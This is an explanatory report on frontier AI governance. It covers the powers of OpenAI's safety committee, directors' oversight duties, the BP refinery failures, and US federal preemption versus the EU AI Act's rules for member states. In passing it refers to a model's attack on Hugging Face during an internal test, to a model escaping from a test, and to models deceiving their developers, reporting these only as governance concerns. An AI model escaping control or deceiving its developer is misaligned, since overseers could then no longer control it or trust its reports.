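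When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. It is now a committee of the Foundation with much greater authority. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of the company, but he can attend all of its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

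The committee oversees safety in the development and deployment of models. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The contract matters because the company is a separate legal person, and a committee of one company has no automatic authority over another.

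Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority is public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which actions need approval. The memorandum is clearest about releases. The committee's power to require safeguards should also cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, but the memorandum does not expressly mention stopping such a test.

**Notice and the courts.** The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

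- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general can hire experts to review the change and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs. A material change to the committee's authority also requires advance notice, but with no minimum period. For amendments to the committee's contract, the nonprofit and the company only have to supply the text "promptly", which could be after the amendment takes effect.

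These clauses give the attorney general time to object but no veto. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. It sets no penalty for a breach.

The only parties to the agreement are the attorney general and the nonprofit. Many of the promises concern what the company will do, so the attorney general would ordinarily enforce them by requiring the nonprofit to use its control over the company. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, a subsidiary, signed for the nonprofit. California can still sue the company directly under its general laws, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over the Hugging Face attack names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

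### How the nonprofit has used its powers

The best public evidence that the committee restrains the company is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model in practice on many other occasions. He also testified that the company had not pushed back.

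This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But the quoted testimony leaves out which models were delayed, for how long and why. It also does not show what would happen if the company refused, because the company apparently never has.

Critics doubt that the committee is independent enough for such a conflict. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review published a year after the agreement, counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation considered removing the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of those voting would be judging themselves. The memorandum requires annual training on their separate duties, but training does not remove this conflict of interest.

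OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, since directors who help run the company know its plans, and a board that relied on briefings would be easier to mislead. But Kolter already receives the company's board papers and attends its board meetings without being a company director, and the other Foundation directors could do the same.

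The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. Besides its 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at closing, it has a warrant for additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias release decisions by the committee, which is supposed to check the financial incentive for speed.

Staffing is another weakness. In September 2026, the nonprofit had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone there was dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified during the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

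The nonprofit could fix a staff shortage itself. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A shortage would therefore suggest that the nonprofit had not asked for more staff or had not insisted.

### The deadlines of October 2026

OpenAI had one year from the restructuring to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It announced Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and later advised the US government's centre for testing AI models. He also joined the safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation,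 he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Delaware's justice department summarised its condition as requiring that at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment meets it. California's slightly different wording requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. If "current" means in office when OpenAI signed the memorandum, Christiano does not count, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. If it means in office at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise hostile, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement.

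The appointment adds expertise and an independent voice. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. It also argues that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. It is difficult for outsiders to judge a committee this way when its contract and decisions are mostly secret.

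It is less clear whether OpenAI met its duty to report. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least annually. This most naturally means the first was due by late October 2026, but the memorandum sets no calendar date, so OpenAI could dispute that deadline. Not For Private Gain found in September that no report had appeared, and there is no clear evidence that OpenAI has published one since.

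### Approval chains at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework sets out a chain of approval below the board. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a chosen delegate then decides, and may reject the recommendation. The board's safety committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

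Anthropic's chain is similar in the middle but differs at the top. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised several times, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Before going ahead, they send their decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority.

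The Trust receives information about a release but, unlike OpenAI's committee, has no veto over it under the policy. It influences the company by choosing directors, which is slow. But its trustees don't sit on the company's board, so it avoids OpenAI's problem of directors supervising themselves. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's annual account of its progress, ends with commentary from the Trust.

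Google DeepMind's framework leaves approval to internal councils. One of these is Google-wide, which helps with the problem of governing a model that one unit builds and several others sell, a problem OpenAI and Anthropic have on a smaller scale. But the framework gives no outside body the power to overrule the councils.

### Directors' duty of oversight

Directors can be personally liable if they make no effort to find out whether their company is obeying the law. The rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over alleged kickbacks to doctors. Most large American companies, including OpenAI Group and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely define their directors' duties.

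Delaware's Supreme Court restated the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty if they

1. completely fail to set up any system for reporting and control, or
2. set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings.

Both require bad faith, so an honest mistake or a system that works badly is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on.

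*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a shareholder's claim against directors for failing to oversee safety can survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no procedure requiring managers to report problems. The company answered that it followed food regulations and that managers received safety reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that only made ice cream, and the board itself had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim over the 737 MAX crashes, which settled in 2021 for $237.5 million.

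By the same reasoning, the board of a company whose main business is frontier AI should have a regular way of learning about dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards in every division and subsidiary. A claim against the directors is strongest when the company has broken a law. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks, so breaking a voluntary safety promise may not be enough. Plaintiffs have a stronger case where SB 53 makes the company's framework binding, because a board with no means of learning whether its divisions follow the framework is then neglecting a legal duty.

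In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that the duty of oversight extends beyond directors to officers, within their own areas of responsibility. The head of a product division who hides a skipped review from the board could therefore be personally liable.

Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, not to people harmed by its products. The parent is the only shareholder of a wholly owned subsidiary, so it decides whether the subsidiary sues its own directors. The parent's shareholders can sometimes sue on the subsidiary's behalf, but they have to show that both boards are unfit to decide whether to sue.

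This duty is compatible with *Bestfoods*, although that case gives a parent a reason to keep its distance from a subsidiary's safety work. The Supreme Court accepted there that a parent may monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable for its pollution. The parent's board can therefore demand regular safety reports from a laboratory it owns.

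### BP's five American refineries

A corporate group can have a safety policy, a chain of command and a board that receives reports, and still fail to prevent accidents at its hazardous sites. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP appointed an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at all five of its US refineries. The panel reported in January 2007.

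The panel found that BP had no common safety culture across the five refineries. Each had its own, and some were much better than others. But the panel found instances of staff tolerating serious departures from safe practice at all five, so replacing the manager at Texas City would not have solved the problem.

BP had given its refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety (preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases), and it had not effectively held managers or executives accountable for the results. Headquarters also sent the refineries so many separate initiatives that they overloaded the staff, with little guidance on which mattered most.

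BP's leaders also took a falling rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls and vehicle accidents, as a sign that the refineries were safe. But the injury rate is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion, which happens rarely and can kill many people at once. An AI company could make the same mistake if its board counted completed reviews or blocked harmful prompts while the main danger was a model escaping from a test. Those numbers could improve without that danger shrinking.

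BP audited its refineries, but the panel found that the audits focused on legal compliance and that the company sometimes failed to fix the problems they uncovered. The panel did not find enough evidence to conclude that BP had deliberately withheld money from safety. The failure it described did not require anyone to defy headquarters. Local managers kept production going, headquarters assumed that its policy was working, and the reports headquarters received gave it little reason to think otherwise.

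The panel recommended that BP's board appoint an independent monitor to report directly to the board on the refineries' progress for at least five years. BP agreed, but in 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed fining it $87 million, then the largest fine in the regulator's history. Most of the fine was for hazards at Texas City that BP had promised to correct after the explosion.

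## Binding the states of a federation: override, minimum standards and money in the United States

To apply the same AI safety rules in every state, the US Congress can impose them directly on developers and displace state law, or it can pay states to cooperate. It cannot order a state to pass a safety law. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither a national law on frontier AI nor a ban on state laws on it, so the state laws remained in effect.

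### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can expressly preempt, or displace, state rules by naming them in a statute. Courts can also find that a statute preempts state law by implication, either because Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states or because a state rule conflicts with a federal one. Two rules conflict if nobody can obey both, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do.

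A state rule does not conflict with a federal one just because it is stricter. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules let Florida growers ship avocados that met standards for picking date, weight and size. California refused avocados with less than 8% oil, which kept out some Florida fruit. The Supreme Court found no conflict, because the federal rule was a minimum and growers could meet both standards by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

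In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), by contrast, the Court held that a state's courts could not make Honda liable for selling a car without an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and liability would have taken away that choice. The federal rule implicitly set a ceiling on what states could require, so a legislator who wants a rule to set only a floor should say so in its text.

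Without a federal AI statute, a state AI law has little to conflict with. Opponents can still argue that it burdens trade between the states, because the Constitution limits such burdens even where Congress has not acted. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside California, so a challenge on this ground looks difficult.

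### Why Congress cannot order a state to legislate

Federal law can bind companies and individuals, but under the anti-commandeering rule Congress may not command state governments to regulate on its behalf. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress cannot compel state and local officers to run a federal programme. It struck down part of a gun law that ordered local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready.

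*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) applied the rule to prohibitions. A 1992 federal law forbade most states to authorise sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. The Court sided with New Jersey, holding that forbidding a legislature to pass a law intrudes on the state as much as ordering it to pass one.

Preemption clauses usually contain words such as "no state may", but they can survive *Murphy* if they give private parties rights or duties. Federal law forbids states to regulate airline fares, for example, and the Court treated this as valid because it gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control. The clause on sports betting gave private parties no rights or duties. A ban on state AI safety laws could pass this test by giving developers a right to operate free of those laws, and it would be more likely to survive a challenge if Congress also imposed federal duties on developers.

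If Congress wants incident reporting in a state that has no law on it, it can require every frontier developer there to report to a federal office and fine those that don't. But it cannot make the state's legislature pass a reporting law or make the state's emergency officials read the reports. Because the federal duty falls on developers, the state can't undercut it by failing to pass a law. The state can refuse to help, which leaves the federal government to pay for its own inspectors and lawyers.

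Congress can also let states choose between regulating to a federal standard and leaving regulation to a federal agency. In workplace safety, about twenty states run their own programmes for private employers. These programmes must be at least as effective as the federal one, and the federal agency covers private employers elsewhere.

### What Congress can buy

Congress can attach conditions to money that it could not impose as orders. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. The decision also set limits:

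- Congress must spend the money for the general welfare.
- It must state the condition clearly, so that a state knows what it is accepting.
- The condition must relate to the purpose of the money.
- The condition must not require the state to violate the Constitution.
- The financial pressure must not amount to compulsion.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven of the Court's nine justices held that a funding threat was unconstitutional because it amounted to compulsion. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and a state that refused to take part in the expansion risked losing all its existing Medicaid money. For an average state that was more than 10% of its budget, whereas South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1% in the earlier case. Pressure becomes compulsion somewhere between those two figures, but nobody knows where.

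Congress could therefore offer each state $20 million to run an incident-reporting office, on condition that the state adopts a 15-day deadline. A state that dislikes the condition can refuse the money.

### One deadline, three states

Suppose federal law requires developers to report a safety incident within 15 days. State A already requires a report within 72 hours, State B allows 30 days, and State C has no rule. A developer that operates in all three discovers an incident at noon on 1 March.

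| | No federal law | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (72 hours) | Report by 4 March | Report by 16 March | Report to the state by 4 March and to the federal office by 16 March |
| State B (30 days) | Report by 31 March | Report by 16 March | Report by 16 March |
| State C (no rule) | No report | Report by 16 March | Report by 16 March |

The ceiling and the floor give the same result in States B and C, where federal law raises the standard. They differ only in State A, where officials could wait twelve days longer for the news under a ceiling. A floor is enough to stop any state from undercutting the shared commitment. A ceiling also stops states from going further, which makes the rules uniform.

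As a side effect, a floor lets the strictest state set the reporting deadline for the whole country in practice. When people use a model everywhere, an incident with it happens in all three states at once, so the developer has to meet State A's deadline. Once the developer has written that report, sending copies to the other states takes little work.

These numbers are close to the real ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyzes the draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 and compares its 15-day deadline with those in state laws. California also allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

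### The Senate vote and Executive Order 14365

Congress first tried to stop state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led an effort to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, through a provision in a budget bill. The provision would also have taken funding from states that enforced AI rules, according to Butler (2025) in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Negotiators offered to shorten the ban to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

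President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job was to challenge state AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to deny certain broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, and told other agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states whose laws conflicted with the administration's AI policy (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the administration would not target laws that protect children online.

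An executive order instructs federal agencies, but it is not a statute and cannot override state law by itself. Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, agrees with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, on this point. The task force can sue a state, but it has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal statute forbids the state's law.

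The broadband condition uses BEAD, a programme that Congress funded with about $42.5 billion in 2021. The order covers only "non-deployment" funds, money not needed to build networks. Suppose a state with an annual budget of $60 billion stood to lose $300 million, or 0.5% of one year's budget. That share is much closer to the one at stake in *Dole* than in *NFIB*, so the state would struggle to show compulsion.

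A state challenging the condition would have better arguments on other grounds. Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on federal grants, and the broadband statute has none about AI laws. States joined the programme years before the order, so they could not have knowingly accepted the condition. The link between rural broadband and safety reports on frontier models is also thin, although the order's stated rationale is that a patchwork of AI laws would hold back services that depend on fast networks. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

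The administration has also used political pressure. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill (HB 286) that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The letter had no legal force. Despite the White House's opposition to his bill, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary.

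### The FTC's theory and the Colorado suits

The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban displaces state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

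That is an ordinary summary of preemption law, but it is controversial to find a conflict between a state AI law and a general consumer protection statute that never mentions AI. An agency can displace state law through binding regulations if Congress has given it the power to make them, but a policy statement only announces how the agency reads the law, and courts can disagree. EPIC told the commission in July that it had no authority to preempt state law at all.

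The theory also fits frontier safety laws poorly. SB 53, for example, does not regulate what developers' models may output. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, was a more natural target. It aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new law drops important safety and testing requirements.

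It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed, since Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act and the legislature had already postponed its start. But a suit can weaken a state law without a judgment if the state decides the law is not worth defending. Because the legislature rewrote the act, the case settled nothing about preemption. By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a ruling that other states would have to take into account.

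### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

*Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a White House framework asked Congress for a statute preempting state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those protecting children and consumers, and their rules on government use of AI. The framework opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

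On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan had already faced considerable opposition to the preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft combined preemption with federal duties. It would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. The audit provisions in *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

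The sponsors then split the draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July. The sponsors put the frontier safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

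| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's proposal, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate AI model development | Those that put new obligations on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Those less protective than the federal law |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No expiry date | Not announced |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Wider reporting, details not announced |
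| Outside review | Licensed auditors every six months for large developers | Annual audits for large developers, plus continuing assessment of very large ones | Adds audits on the use of AI to build new AI |

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it would require large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. But the bill defines "large" differently. Over the past three years, the developer and its affiliates must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which California leaves to the developers.

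Each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a federally licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether the safeguards were good enough, including those for models used internally, and report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to the recommendations. The bill itself does not require the developer to adopt them, so a firm that rejected one would mainly face publicity, further scrutiny and the risk of an emergency order.

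Such an order could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. For most other breaches, the maximum would be $1 million a day, so a developer that published its framework 30 days late would risk $30 million. In California, the maximum for the same delay would be $1 million if a court treated it as a single violation.

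The bill is also stricter about incidents than California's law. Besides the shorter deadline, it counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, but OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which reportedly fell outside SB 53.

An emergency order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, which should prevent a corporate group from moving a suspended model to a sister company. But the bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. SB 53 avoids the problem by covering both direct and indirect control. Congress could fix what looks like a drafting mistake with one word. Without that fix, a court might still correct the mistake,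 and the order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer break it.

State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law. Because they would volunteer, the arrangement avoids the problem in *Printz*. But a suit by the US attorney general over the same violations would put a state's suit on hold.

### What it would take from the states

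Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause targets laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

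The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. California could argue that SB 53 is already in force and so imposes no new obligations. Developers would answer that "new" means beyond what federal law requires, and would cite the sponsors' summary. A court would probably look for a reading that gives the clause some effect on the laws it was written to address.

All three areas concern telling outsiders about risk or letting outsiders check it. A state law that directly required a safeguard, such as better security for model weights, would not obviously fall within any of them. Neither would SB 53's duty to comply with a framework, as distinct from its duty to publish one. A court might still find that such rules obstruct the federal scheme, as the state claim did in *Geier*.

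The clause is also wider than the duties that replace state law, because it protects every AI developer, including those too small for the federal rules. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the federal threshold, would have no duties under the bill, and a state could not make it disclose its catastrophic risks. The under secretary could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models could be trained with less computation, only Congress could extend the rules to them.

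The bill could also free developers from state duties before the federal ones begin. It sets no later starting date for preemption, but developers would have at least a year before they needed a federal framework or audit, and the federal office would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to keep state laws in place until their replacements were ready. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill, unlike SB 53, gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

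### Trahan's floor

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill. It included what she calls "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. She had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

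Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. Suppose the federal rule gives developers 72 hours to report any loss of control, while a state gives them 24 hours but covers only incidents that injure someone. The state's rule is faster but narrower. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, they might hold that the federal rule overrides the state's. If they compared them duty by duty, the developer would report injuries to the state within 24 hours and everything else to the federal office within 72. Comparing duty by duty keeps more protection but produces more paperwork. A federal agency makes a similar comparison when it approves a state's workplace safety programme, and Congress could give the under secretary the job of comparing AI laws.

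The votes are uncertain too. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, and Trahan would have to reintroduce her version. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a floor in the House, but four short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. The White House has asked for the opposite of a floor, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and up to 290 representatives. A floor will therefore need some Republican support.

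### One national rule or stricter states

The strongest argument for a single federal rule is that the risk crosses state lines. A model trained in California can help someone build a weapon in Ohio, whose residents have no vote in California. The federal government also has intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that states lack, and one office that receives every incident report can spot a pattern faster than several offices that each receive only some of them.

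They also object to the cost of complying with inconsistent rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December debate that included Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Schruers said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He added that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from difficult states.

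Those are real problems for AI regulation in general, but they apply less to frontier safety. Few companies can train a frontier model, and none of them are small businesses. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are also very similar, and a developer can comply with all three by following the strictest. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than 90% of that is extra tax revenue, based on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The estimate does not measure the cost of complying with frontier safety laws.

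Defenders of state law can point out that three states passed frontier safety laws while Congress passed none, and that the FRONTIER Act's framework duty copies California's. States can also correct their mistakes sooner. When the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53, OpenAI could ask California to close it, whereas under a federal ceiling it would have to ask Congress. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the draft's preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court.

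The two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than on anything else. Fiefia wants states to keep control over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, but accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler would let Congress set a national standard if it matched the strongest state protections, and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. So the disagreement is largely about whether Congress would keep a national rule up to date. Fiefia said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, which strengthens the objection. If Congress insists on a ceiling, an expiry date would at least force it to revisit the rules.

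### California's rules for cities and for federal reports

California has taken both sides of this argument. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state has thus imposed a ceiling on its local governments and given developers a single rule. The anti-commandeering principle does not protect cities from the state, because it protects states, and cities get their powers from the state.

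SB 53 allows a federal standard to substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. Under the text in AGORA, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. The federal standard can qualify even if it doesn't require reports to California. But a developer that makes the declaration and then misses a federal deadline also breaks California law, so the state can still punish it. If the federal standard later falls below California's, the office must withdraw the designation.

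The June draft might not have qualified, because it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer. The FRONTIER Act includes them and has a shorter deadline than California's, so the state could probably accept it. A developer would then write one report for both governments, without any preemption. The arrangement covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to meet California's separate rules on frameworks.

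## Binding member states under the EU AI Act

The EU can order its member states to run its programmes, whereas Congress cannot give American states such orders. The AI Act requires all 27 member states to appoint authorities to enforce it, give those authorities enough staff and set penalties for companies. The deadline for appointing the authorities was 2 August 2025, but 16 states had not finished in November 2026. The EU can take these states to court and eventually fine them, but this often takes years, and the Commission can choose not to bring a case.

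### How the AI Act binds a state

The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to pass its own law to achieve it. A regulation is law in every state without national legislation, under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The AI Act is a regulation, so a company in Slovakia has to obey it even though Slovakia has not appointed anyone to check that it does.

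If national law conflicts with an EU regulation, the regulation prevails. The EU's Court of Justice established this principle in *Costa v ENEL* (1964). In *Simmenthal* (1978), the Court held that every national court must set aside the conflicting law itself, without waiting for parliament to repeal it.

Suppose a member state passed a law that let shops use AI to monitor their cashiers' emotions. The AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A cashier could ask a local court to disregard the national law and order the shop to stop. The act's newest ban covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission has confirmed that people can enforce this ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

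### Where a state can be stricter

On the matters it regulates, the AI Act mostly stops member states from imposing stricter rules of their own. Its first recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation) says that the act prevents states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. A state that required frontier developers to obtain a national licence before releasing a model would probably lose in court.

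The act and the treaty leave room for stricter rules in a few areas:

- **Work.** States can give employees more protection when employers use AI, and can allow collective agreements that do so.
- **Biometric identification.** States can restrict facial recognition further than the act does. Police may use it in real time in public places only if national law permits this, so a state can ban the practice by passing no such law.
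- **New scientific evidence.** Under Article 114 of the treaty, a state can ask the Commission to approve a stricter rule that protects the environment or the working environment. The problem must be specific to that state, which would be hard to show for a frontier model on sale across the EU.

The act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so member states keep control of those uses. They can also pass general criminal laws. Italy's AI law of September 2025, for example, made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes, but under Article 3 it adds no duties for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act.

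### Who supervises what

The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. A model is the trained component, while a system is the finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office also supervises some systems.

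| What needs supervision | Supervisor | Effect if a state has appointed no authority |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office | None |
| A chatbot built by the model's provider or another company in its group | AI Office | None |
| AI built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | None |
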